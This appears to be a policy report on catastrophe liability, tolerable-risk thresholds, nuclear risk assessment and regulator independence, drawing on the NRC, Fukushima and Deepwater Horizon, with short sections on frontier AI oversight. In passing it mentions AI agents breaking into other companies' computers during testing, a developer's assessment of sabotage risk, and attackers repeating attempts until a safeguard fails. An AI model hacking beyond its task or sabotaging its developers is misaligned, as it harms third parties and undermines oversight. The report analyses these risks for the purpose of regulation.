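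Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. Suppose an attacker used two companies' models, a textbook and help from a friend. If developers were exclusively liable, victims would not have to sue the firms between the developer and the attacker, but a court would still have to decide which developer should pay and whether the attack would have happened without AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident".

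The evidence that insurers improve safety is mostly theoretical. Trout cites the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who point out that monitoring is expensive and that an insurer who pays for safety research also helps its competitors. He answers that insurers would have to pool their money to cover AI catastrophes, which would remove the competition. But he also argues that insurers may regulate better than governments because the market disciplines them, and a pool without competitors would lose much of that discipline. It is also hard to tell from the nuclear record how much insurers contributed to safety, because American reactors had government inspectors too.

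### Insurers and legislators in 2025 and 2026

Some insurers have been moving away from covering AI risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. Ordinary American policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson Act provides separate cover for those, and AI has no equivalent. A few specialists sell AI insurance. Armilla began offering cover for AI malfunctions through Lloyd's of London in 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits. These policies mainly protect businesses against faulty AI products and are far too small to cover a catastrophe.

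The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove their case. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that incidents involving AI agents, some of them during testing, have since revived calls for such a law.

Some American proposals would limit AI developers' liability, but more recent ones would mostly expand it. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they train and specify their models, according to VentureBeat (2025). In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would impose strict liability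 for catastrophic harm and void any contract that makes someone else cover a developer's costs. Senators from both parties have called for criminal as well as civil liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Shavell had suggested criminal penalties as one answer to the judgment-proof problem, since the threat of prison does not depend on a company's assets.

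According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That description fits an agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test, but it fits less well if someone deliberately uses a model to build a weapon, because the user intended the harm. Even where the clause applies, a developer can't pay more in damages than it has.

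The sponsors also want civil penalties for breaking the bill's safety rules, as they announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A company can owe a penalty for skipping a required test, for example, before anyone is hurt. The penalty can be small enough for the company to pay and still large enough to make the test worth doing.

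## Setting a tolerable frequency for catastrophe

A penalty for skipping a safety test is of little use until somebody has decided what counts as passing. Nuclear regulators made part of that decision by setting a numerical limit on how often a catastrophe may happen, so that engineers could calculate whether a plant was safe enough. F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, gave the idea its best-known form in 1967, when the usual siting rules only required reactors to be a certain distance from towns.

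### Farmer's line

Farmer plotted the size of radioactive releases against their frequency and drew a line separating tolerable risks from intolerable ones. Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, warned that people sometimes mistake such a line for a forecast, when it marks only the limit of what a regulator will accept.

Both scales are logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold increase. On a line with a slope of −1, a release ten times as large must be ten times as rare. A release of 1,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) once in 100 years and one of 10,000 curies once in 1,000 years both average 10 curies a year, and they count as equally bad on this line.

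The line Farmer proposed was steeper. Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, fits it with a formula that implies a slope of about −1.5, so a release ten times as large must be about 32 times as rare. A 10,000-curie release would then be tolerable only once in about 3,200 years, and the average release from such events falls to about 3 curies a year.

The case for a steeper line is that one huge accident may be worse than many small ones with the same total toll. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of an explosion that kills 1,000 people, which the public may judge differently from 1,000 separate traffic deaths. Dutch authorities use a slope of −2 for chemical plants and similar sites. At each site, accidents that kill ten or more people may happen at most once in 100,000 years, and those that kill a hundred or more at most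 once in 10 million years.

Momal also asked colleagues at France's nuclear safety institute how much rarer an accident would have to become for its risk to halve. At least 70 percent of the 37 answers implied some extra aversion to disasters, and the aversion was stronger for an accident as large as Fukushima. The survey supports Farmer only weakly, because many respondents found the questions very hard and seem to have made up a formula on the spot.

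*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that lines like the Dutch one, which limit the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people, lead to inconsistent and sometimes unreasonable choices. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 divided by N, or 1 in 10,000 for ten deaths. A factory whose only possible accident kills ten people, with a chance of 2 in 10,000 a year, is at twice the limit. If the owner splits it into two factories, each with half the chance of the same accident, both pass, although the neighbors are in as much danger as before.

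The line can also allow the more dangerous of two plants and rule out the safer one. Suppose the only possible accident at one plant kills 1,000 people and has a yearly chance of 1.1 in a million. That plant fails because the limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in a million. A second plant passes because it sits exactly on the line for every number of deaths up to 1,000. It kills 0.0075 people a year on average, about seven times as many as the plant that fails.

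Evans and Verlander propose that regulators instead minimize the average harm from accidents. That rule can still give extra weight to large accidents, but someone has to choose the weight openly. Regulators can reduce the problem by treating the line as one consideration among several. According to TU Delft, Dutch authorities must justify a plant's risk even when it is below the line.

### Estimating the frequency of a meltdown

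A limit of this kind is useful only if engineers can estimate frequencies too low to observe. They do this with probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps that happen often enough to have a record. An event tree sets out these steps in order.

Suppose a plant loses grid power once in ten years. Diesel generators should then power the cooling pumps, but they fail 1 time in 100. If they do, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam should take over, and it also fails 1 time in 100.

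| After the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| The generators work | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| The generators fail, the steam pump works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| Both fail and the core is damaged | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |

Core damage by this path is expected to happen once in 100,000 years. Analysts repeat the exercise for burst pipes, fires and every other initiating event they can think of, and add up the frequencies. They can then extend the tree to ask whether the containment holds and how many people a release would harm.

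The multiplication in the last row assumes that the two backups fail independently. Suppose that one generator failure in ten comes from something that also disables the steam pump, such as a flood. The pump's chance of failing once the generators have failed is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 11 percent instead of 1 percent. Core damage becomes eleven times as frequent, about once in 9,200 years. Adding a third backup that also fails 1 time in 100 would cut that frequency by 99 percent if it failed independently of the other two, but by only 8 percent if the flood disables it too.

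In some of the worst nuclear accidents and near misses, a single cause disabled several safety systems at once. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire that damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled several cooling systems. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and the electrical equipment that distributed their power.

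### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work. His team analyzed two American plants and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The executive summary put the yearly chance of a hundred reactors killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million, the same as for meteorites.

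The NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group praised the method and recommended using it more widely, but could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. It found the study's margins of error "greatly understated", partly because data were scarce and failures with a shared cause were hard to model. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable.

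The accident at Three Mile Island two months later began with a minor fault. A valve then stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as large contributors to the risk, while most regulators concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. So the study was a better guide to a plant's weaknesses than to its overall safety.

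### The NRC's safety goals

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals defined relative to the risks people already face. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. An American's yearly chance of dying in an accident was then about 1 in 2,000, so the first goal comes to about 1 in 2 million a year.

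Because these figures depend on weather, evacuation and where people live, the NRC also uses simpler benchmarks for the plant itself. Core damage should happen no more than about once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release of radiation no more than once in 100,000. These benchmarks guide the agency's decisions, but a plant that misses one does not automatically lose its license.

The benchmark is strict if only money is counted. By TEPCO's figures, an accident like Fukushima costs 234 times what a reactor earns in a year. At a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected loss is about 2.3 billion yen a year, or 2 percent of what the reactor earns, even if every case of core damage cost as much as Fukushima.

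The same number is less comforting for the world as a whole. About 440 power reactors are in operation. If each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage a year, the expected total is 0.044 events a year, or about one every 23 years. With three times as many reactors, it would be about one every eight years, unless the new ones were safer.

The record looks slightly worse than the benchmark. At the benchmark rate of one event per 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect two events in about 20,000 reactor-years, but three accidents have destroyed the cores of large power reactors. That is one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one core per 4,000 if each of the three Fukushima reactors counts separately. Even if the true rate matched the benchmark, there would be about a 32 percent chance of three or more accidents, so the record does not show that the world's reactors miss the benchmark. It is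 also a poor guide to the risk at any particular plant, because it combines Soviet reactors without a proper containment with much safer designs.

### As low as reasonably achievable

The safety goals deal with accidents. For the small doses of radiation that workers and neighbors receive in normal operation, American regulators have for fifty years set a fixed limit and required operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) even below that limit. The limit is 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem a year for a member of the public. A whole-body CT scan delivers about 1 rem.

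ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every extra unit of dose adds the same risk of cancer, however small the total. If that is right, a dose below the limit still does some harm, and reducing it is worth some money. NRC guidance values each person-rem avoided (one rem to one person) at about $5,200, so shielding that spares ten workers half a rem each would be worth up to $26,000.

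In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing ALARA from its rules, as part of a wider rewrite that President Trump ordered in May 2025. Operators would instead follow a "graded approach", in which set dose levels below the limit trigger specific precautions. The NRC would keep the limits, and it would also keep a linear model of risk because it found no alternative ready for regulatory use. A new exception would let some workers receive up to 10 rem in a year if they stay within 25 rem over five years. Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reported more than 550 participants at the August meeting. The rule could take effect early in 2027.

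Supporters of dropping ALARA mainly object to the word "reasonably". The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to posting a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and then also telling people to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, according to Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, agreed that people need a number. The NRC (2026) concluded that ALARA can add cost and complexity with no measurable gain in safety. More protection can even do harm. Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, said that a worker in a respirator and full protective gear moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress worse than the small dose avoided, according to McDermott's *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* (2026).

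Critics answer that ALARA already allows for cost. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, told McDermott that the NRC should improve the principle rather than drop it. The NRC took a similar view in 2021, when it rejected petitions to abolish ALARA and explained that operators only had to take reasonable measures, not reach the lowest possible dose. It now says that inspectors and operators have often overlooked this distinction. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the agency to clarify what "reasonable" means and keep the rest.

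Lyman also warned that companies would lose an incentive to protect people. The industry and the NRC reply that work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive anyway, so doses will stay far below the limits. That may well be true at existing plants. But the limit for workers is 5 rem a year, while the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of 2. The NRC had declined to lower its limit partly because workers were receiving much less, but ALARA was in force at the time. Higley suggested that the United States may need the lower limit if ALARA goes.

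The NRC estimates total savings of about $9.5 million a year for all the companies, hospitals and other licensees it regulates, roughly 1.5 percent of what one large TEPCO reactor earns in a year. It says it could not quantify some benefits, and Nieh expects companies designing small new reactors to benefit most.

### Whether AI can have such numbers

Frontier AI developers mostly set capability thresholds. They name an ability in advance, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards once a model has it. Such a threshold includes neither an estimate of the probability of catastrophe nor a limit on it. Developers usually describe the remaining risk in words, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it called the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model very low but not negligible.

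In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended that developers decide how much risk is tolerable and use that to choose their capability thresholds. They advised against basing each release on a calculated probability because they considered the estimates too unreliable.

Several groups have since tried to produce such estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The median estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell to 0.4 percent if safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders were also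 in place.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, came closer to an event tree in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). It built nine models of cyberattacks, divided each attack into steps, and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. Some estimates came from human experts and others from language models simulating experts. A simulation then combined the estimates and carried their uncertainty through to the result. The assumptions are easy to inspect, but most of the inputs are still opinions.

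Experiments can replace some of the opinions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to make a virus, some with AI and some with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet-only group completed the core tasks. Across the individual tasks, the best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.7 to 2.6, so even a careful trial of one step left open whether AI helped at all.

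The trial also shows how quickly such numbers go out of date, because developers have released much stronger models since mid-2025. Most experts in the biorisk survey expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests suggested that a model had already done so in April 2025.

Attackers pose a different problem from faulty valves because they look for the moment when a failure would do the most damage. If a safeguard blocks 99 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts gets through is 95 percent. The attacker can then share the method, which may work on every copy of the model. This is another shared-cause failure, but with someone actively searching for the cause.

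There has also been no AI catastrophe against which anyone could check the total. Nuclear analysts had no catastrophe to check against in 1975, but they could later test their estimates against near misses. For a model that pursues aims of its own, it is unclear even which steps to estimate.

Rough numbers may still be good enough for Sunstein's break-even analysis. The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent in the biorisk survey is 120 times the NRC's core damage benchmark of 1 in 10,000. If a regulator applied that benchmark to the risk AI adds, AI without the safeguards would fail even if the experts had overestimated the increase tenfold. With the safeguards, the increase is 0.1 percentage points, or ten times the benchmark, so AI would just meet it if the experts had overestimated by the same factor.

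## Separating the regulator from the industry's promoters

Governments have often given the same officials the job of promoting an industry and the job of holding its operators to safety benchmarks, such as the NRC's for core damage. Those officials can show the results of promotion every year in licenses issued, barrels pumped or megawatts added, but nobody can count the accidents that good safety work prevented.

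Bad safety work is almost as hard to see. Suppose lax enforcement triples the yearly chance of core damage from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 at each of a country's 54 reactors. The chance of at least one such accident in five years rises from 2.7 percent to 7.8 percent. An official who serves a five-year term still has a 92 percent chance of leaving office with no accident and a growing industry.

A regulator whose only duty is safety may be too cautious, since people blame it for accidents but rarely for reactors that were never built. That is the main complaint against the NRC today. But companies immediately notice and complain about excessive rules, while a missing rule may go unnoticed until an accident happens.

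### Six parts of independence

A law that calls a regulator independent doesn't settle much. Independence has at least six parts, and outsiders can check each of them.

| Part | What to check |
|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Whether the regulator has duties that conflict with safety |
| Appointment and removal | Who chooses its heads, and whether that person can fire them over an unwelcome decision |
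| Budget | Who controls the money, and whether they also promote the industry |
| Technical staff | Whether its engineers can check an operator's analysis without the operator's help |
| Access to sites and data | Whether inspectors can go anywhere and demand any record |
| Power to stop work | Whether it can halt operations on its own authority, and whether it ever has |

### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

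In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the new industry and to regulate it. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a growing number of critics during the 1960s said the AEC's rules on reactor safety, radiation and siting were too weak.

The AEC had skilled engineers, good access to the plants and the power to suspend a license, but its mandate and budget weakened it as a regulator. The same five commissioners were responsible for the industry's growth and its safety, and the division that developed new reactors also controlled the money for safety research. Small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971 suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheated core. The division's head, Milton Shaw, was by then putting most of its effort into the fast breeder, a new type of reactor. At public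 hearings in 1972 and 1973, several AEC researchers testified that they doubted the agency's rules for emergency cooling.

By 1974, supporters of nuclear power wanted regulation separated from promotion as much as its critics did. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act that October, and the NRC took over regulation in January 1975. Development went to a separate agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

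The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, and it had its own research office. It also used its power to stop work, ordering five reactors to shut down in March 1979 because of an error in the calculations of how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. But most of its staff and rules came from the AEC, and two weeks later the accident at Three Mile Island exposed how much the NRC had overlooked.

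### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident, parliament appointed a ten-member commission with the power to demand documents. Its findings, in the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), include three occasions when NISA knew of a danger and left it to the operators:

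- From 2006, NISA and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions, but gave it no specific instructions.
- NISA required operators to check their plants against a new earthquake guideline, officially by June 2009. TEPCO moved its own deadline to January 2016, and NISA let it. When the earthquake came, TEPCO had not reinforced any of the three reactors that melted down.
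- NISA told operators that they need not plan for a total loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification for this. The commission had to use its legal powers to get the evidence, because NISA did not respond to several requests.

The commission called this regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It blamed NISA's lack of expertise as well as its place in the ministry. Regulators and operators had assured the public for years that the plants were safe, so admitting a new danger could have led to lawsuits and shutdowns.

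NISA had some power to halt operations. In 2002 it kept one of the Fukushima reactors shut for a year after TEPCO had faked leak tests. But Japanese law did not clearly let NISA make operators bring old reactors up to new standards, so it relied on persuasion for the most important upgrades.

The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. Those habits may explain some of what happened inside TEPCO, but the AEC had similar trouble in a very different culture.

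The commission recommended a regulator independent of promoters, operators and politicians, with commissioners selected by parliament. It also wanted a strict no-return rule barring staff from going back to the ministries that promote nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012, follows much of this advice. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for five-year terms with the consent of both houses of parliament. The Authority is attached to the Environment Ministry but makes its own decisions, and it can require old reactors to meet new standards. It followed the advice on staff less strictly. Most of its first employees came from NISA, and the no-return rule allowed exceptions for five years.

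The Authority's record is better than NISA's, but it has flaws. In 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because an active fault might lie beneath it, the first refusal under the new standards. But in 2022 its officials met privately with industry ministry staff at least seven times to discuss replacing the 40-year limit on reactor life, before the commissioners had formally taken up the question.

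NISA failed even though Japan belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety throughout the agency's existence. Article 8 of the convention, in force since 1996, obliges member countries to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy, and to give the regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. Because the article requires separate functions but not separate institutions, a government can claim to comply while keeping regulation and promotion in one ministry. The main check is a review by other members every three years. A 2014 European Union directive is more specific, requiring a separate budget for the regulator and barring it from taking outside instructions on its regulatory decisions.

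### The offshore drilling agency

The US Minerals Management Service (MMS), created in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and regulated their safety. On 20 April 2010 a well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and spilling about 4.9 million barrels of oil. Ken Salazar, then interior secretary, said MMS had "three distinct and conflicting missions", as The Regulatory Review reported.

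MMS was also weak on most other aspects of independence. Its director had no fixed term and answered to an interior secretary who wanted more drilling. According to *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well spill* (Snow, 2010), the agency's scientific knowledge was so limited that the government had to bring in more experts from other agencies and the oil industry during the spill.

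MMS inspectors could visit rigs and halt drilling, but they had few rules to enforce on critical safety points. Hours before the blowout, the crew misread a pressure test of whether cement had sealed the well, and no federal regulation required the test or explained how to do it. Consultants had also repeatedly warned MMS about blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency.

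Salazar moved royalty collection to a separate office in 2010 and divided leasing from safety enforcement in October 2011. A presidential commission on the spill had wanted him to create a safety agency whose head would serve a fixed term, but he left the new safety bureau under the interior secretary's control, which made the split easy to reverse.

On 10 July 2026 the Interior Department reversed the separation, merging leasing and safety into one bureau. In *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Secretary Doug Burgum argues that the two bureaus had duplicate leadership and computer systems, and that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies, not how MMS was organized. The new rules on well control and blowout preventers remain in force, and the department carries out about 12,000 inspections a year.

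The presidential commission blamed weak regulation as well as the companies. Burgum kept royalty collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest, so he evidently accepts that structure matters for money. Former investigators have warned that the merger could weaken safety oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The administration has also proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 percent, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office. A cut that size may do more harm than the merger.

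### Whether formal independence helps

Severe accidents are too rare to allow a comparison of accident rates under independent and dependent regulators. Researchers have instead studied, mostly outside nuclear power, whether legal independence changes how regulators behave. In 2007 Martino Maggetti compared a group of West European regulators and found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. A larger comparison by Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop in 2013 found that regulators with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent from politicians. The two results are compatible if legal protection helps on average but often fails in particular cases.

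Christopher Carrigan found that American regulators with other duties tended to perform worse than those that only regulated. But he doubted that oil companies had captured the Minerals Management Service (MMS). In his account, Congress, presidents and much of the public wanted more offshore oil, and the agency gave it to them. A separate safety bureau would have faced the same pressure.

Capture can return through staffing after a formal split. Regulators need people who understand the industry, and most of those people have worked in it or hope to. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that an MMS inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating a job there. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners grant more patents to the firms that later hire them. But a 2015 study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission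 found that those who later moved to private law firms had generally been more aggressive enforcers, perhaps because tough enforcement showed their skill to future employers. A ban on moving between the two sides would prevent some favors, but the regulator would also lose good engineers.

Assumptions shared by the regulator and the industry are harder to control than favoritism because they can weaken oversight without anyone doing a favor. In a ten-year follow-up, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) described "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks and treats a passing grade as a guarantee of safety. Neither side has a reason to ask about dangers the tasks don't cover.

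The NRC, though legally independent, had its own lapse in 2001. Its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year to look for cracks, but after the operator objected, the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the operator the cost of an early shutdown.

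### The NRC since 2025

In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their draft rules to the White House for review. On 23 May he signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), and three weeks later he fired Christopher Hanson, one of the commission's five members. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. According to NOTUS, Trump himself had first appointed Hanson in 2020. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reports that a White House spokeswoman explained only that organizations are more effective when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

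The changes since then affect all six parts of the NRC's independence, though some of them are still proposals.

| Part | Before 2025 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Safety; since 2024, also not limiting nuclear power unnecessarily | The order adds "facilitating nuclear power" |
| Appointment and removal | Five-year terms, removal only for cause | The president can probably fire commissioners at will |
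| Budget | Mostly fees from the industry | The order caps hourly fees to enforce deadlines |
| Technical staff | Nearly 350 people hired in the last year before Trump returned | 443 departures and 57 arrivals by mid-February 2026 |
| Access to sites and data | Regular inspections and event reports | Proposals for fewer of both |
| Power to stop work | The NRC can order a shutdown | Unchanged in law, but commissioners who use it risk dismissal |

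The staffing figures come from a March 2026 investigation by ProPublica. ProPublica also reported that Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer, told colleagues to assume the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do".

The Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from being fired without cause. The ruling covered only the FTC, but similar protections at other agencies are now on weak legal ground, according to *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (National Law Review, 2026) lists the NRC among the agencies affected.

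Other legal protections remain. At most three NRC commissioners may belong to the same party, and at least three must be present to act, as one participant pointed out in a discussion among former commissioners and senior staff summarized in *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026). However, a president who fired both members of the other party would still have a quorum of three. If Congress raised the quorum to four, the NRC could not act without at least one member from outside the president's party. The Congressional Research Service mentions quorum rules as an option but warns that they can also stop an agency from acting.

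The NRC is rewriting most of its rules. In a letter of 18 September 2026, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Besides the proposal to drop ALARA, three rules the NRC issued that autumn affect who checks a reactor's safety.

A rule now lets companies seeking a commercial reactor license rely partly on safety authorizations that the Energy Department or the War Department gave to a demonstration model. The NRC describes this as an additional way to show that a design is safe, and it still decides whether to grant the license. But the Energy Department inherited the AEC's job of developing nuclear power, so the rule returns part of the safety review to a promoter of the industry.

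The NRC has also limited its independent advisory committee on reactor safety to novel or safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The third rule sets schedules for hearings where members of the public challenge a license. These hearings often took years, and most should now finish in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

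### The argument over reform

Supporters of reform point out that the United States authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those authorized since have entered commercial operation. In the order, Trump blames the NRC for guarding against remote risks while ignoring the harm from other fuels, such as air pollution. He also objects that charging by the hour rewards slow reviews, and he gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor. NuScale, which designs small reactors, has said it spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for approval. Some rules also suit only large conventional plants. Supporters told ProPublica that requiring fences of a certain height makes little sense for a reactor buried in the ground. Members of both parties in Congress accepted part of this case in 2024, when they told the NRC not to limit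 nuclear power unnecessarily.

Slow licensing explains only part of the delay, though. For the two recent reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, licensing took about four years and construction took more than eleven.

TEPCO's figures show roughly how much risk a faster license is worth. Opening a large reactor a year earlier brings in about 100 billion yen. If core damage costs as much as Fukushima and the reactor runs for sixty years, that gain disappears once the faster review adds more than about 1 in 14,000 to the yearly chance of core damage. This leaves out the pollution the reactor would prevent and the lower weight investors give to distant losses, so the true limit is probably somewhat higher. Saving a year is clearly worthwhile if it only removes paperwork that never finds a fault, but it may not be if it shortens a review that sometimes finds serious ones.

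The former officials in Bowen and Ponangi's summary worried mostly about later harm. One saw no immediate safety problem but expected that the people responsible would have left government by the time one appeared. Others feared that staff would stop raising objections if they thought their managers could not protect them, and some current employees told ProPublica that this was already happening. Several supporters of nuclear power are also uneasy. The American Nuclear Society (2025) warned that firing commissioners without cause creates uncertainty that could delay new reactors. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which favors many of the new rules, wants the NRC to publish how each commissioner votes (*NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*).

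The critics have the stronger case on independence, because the NRC can work faster without giving it up. It can adopt deadlines, shorter hearings and rules that suit small reactors even if the president cannot fire its commissioners.

### Evidence that would settle it

A decade without an accident would again be weak evidence that the new rules are safe. At the benchmark rate of core damage, American reactors have a 91 percent chance of avoiding an accident over the next decade. If the new rules made core damage ten times as likely, the reactors would still have a 39 percent chance.

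A change would show up much sooner in more frequent events, such as failures of safety equipment, unplanned shutdowns and serious inspection findings, and in workers' radiation doses. Murray and Kaptur asked the NRC for baseline data on several such measures, for its staff's formal objections to the changes, and for the results that would make it restore an old requirement. If the NRC named those results in advance, either side would find them harder to explain away later.

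Some of the proposed changes would make this evidence harder to collect. One would reduce reporting of non-emergency events, according to SEJ's *A ‘Wholesale Revision’ Of US Nuclear Rules Is On The Table* (2026), and ProPublica cites a draft that would cut the time for emergency-preparedness inspections by 56 percent. A drop in reported problems could then reflect either safer plants or less inspection and reporting. The NRC could tell the difference by keeping the old inspections and reporting at a random sample of plants for several years.

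The benefits are easier to measure. If licenses come faster and companies then finish more reactors, slow licensing was holding them back. The NRC could also run old applications with known design flaws through its new, shorter process and count how many of the flaws reviewers catch.

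## Who examines frontier AI developers, and on what terms

No American or European agency licenses frontier AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors. Several kinds of examiner check the developers, but most can do so only with the developer's permission.

| Examiner | Who grants access | Who pays | Who may redact | Power to stop anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The developer | British taxpayers | Set by agreement | None |
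| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The developer | American taxpayers | Set by agreement | None |
| EU AI Office | The law | The EU | The developer, but only in what the public sees | Can have a model restricted or withdrawn in the EU |
| Nonprofit evaluators | The developer | Mostly donors | Usually the developer | None |
| Commercial auditors | The developer | The developer | Set by contract | Can refuse to sign off |
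| Internal safety teams | The employer | The employer | The employer | Can advise executives, who decide |

The British and American institutes test models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, send in experts to test a model, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

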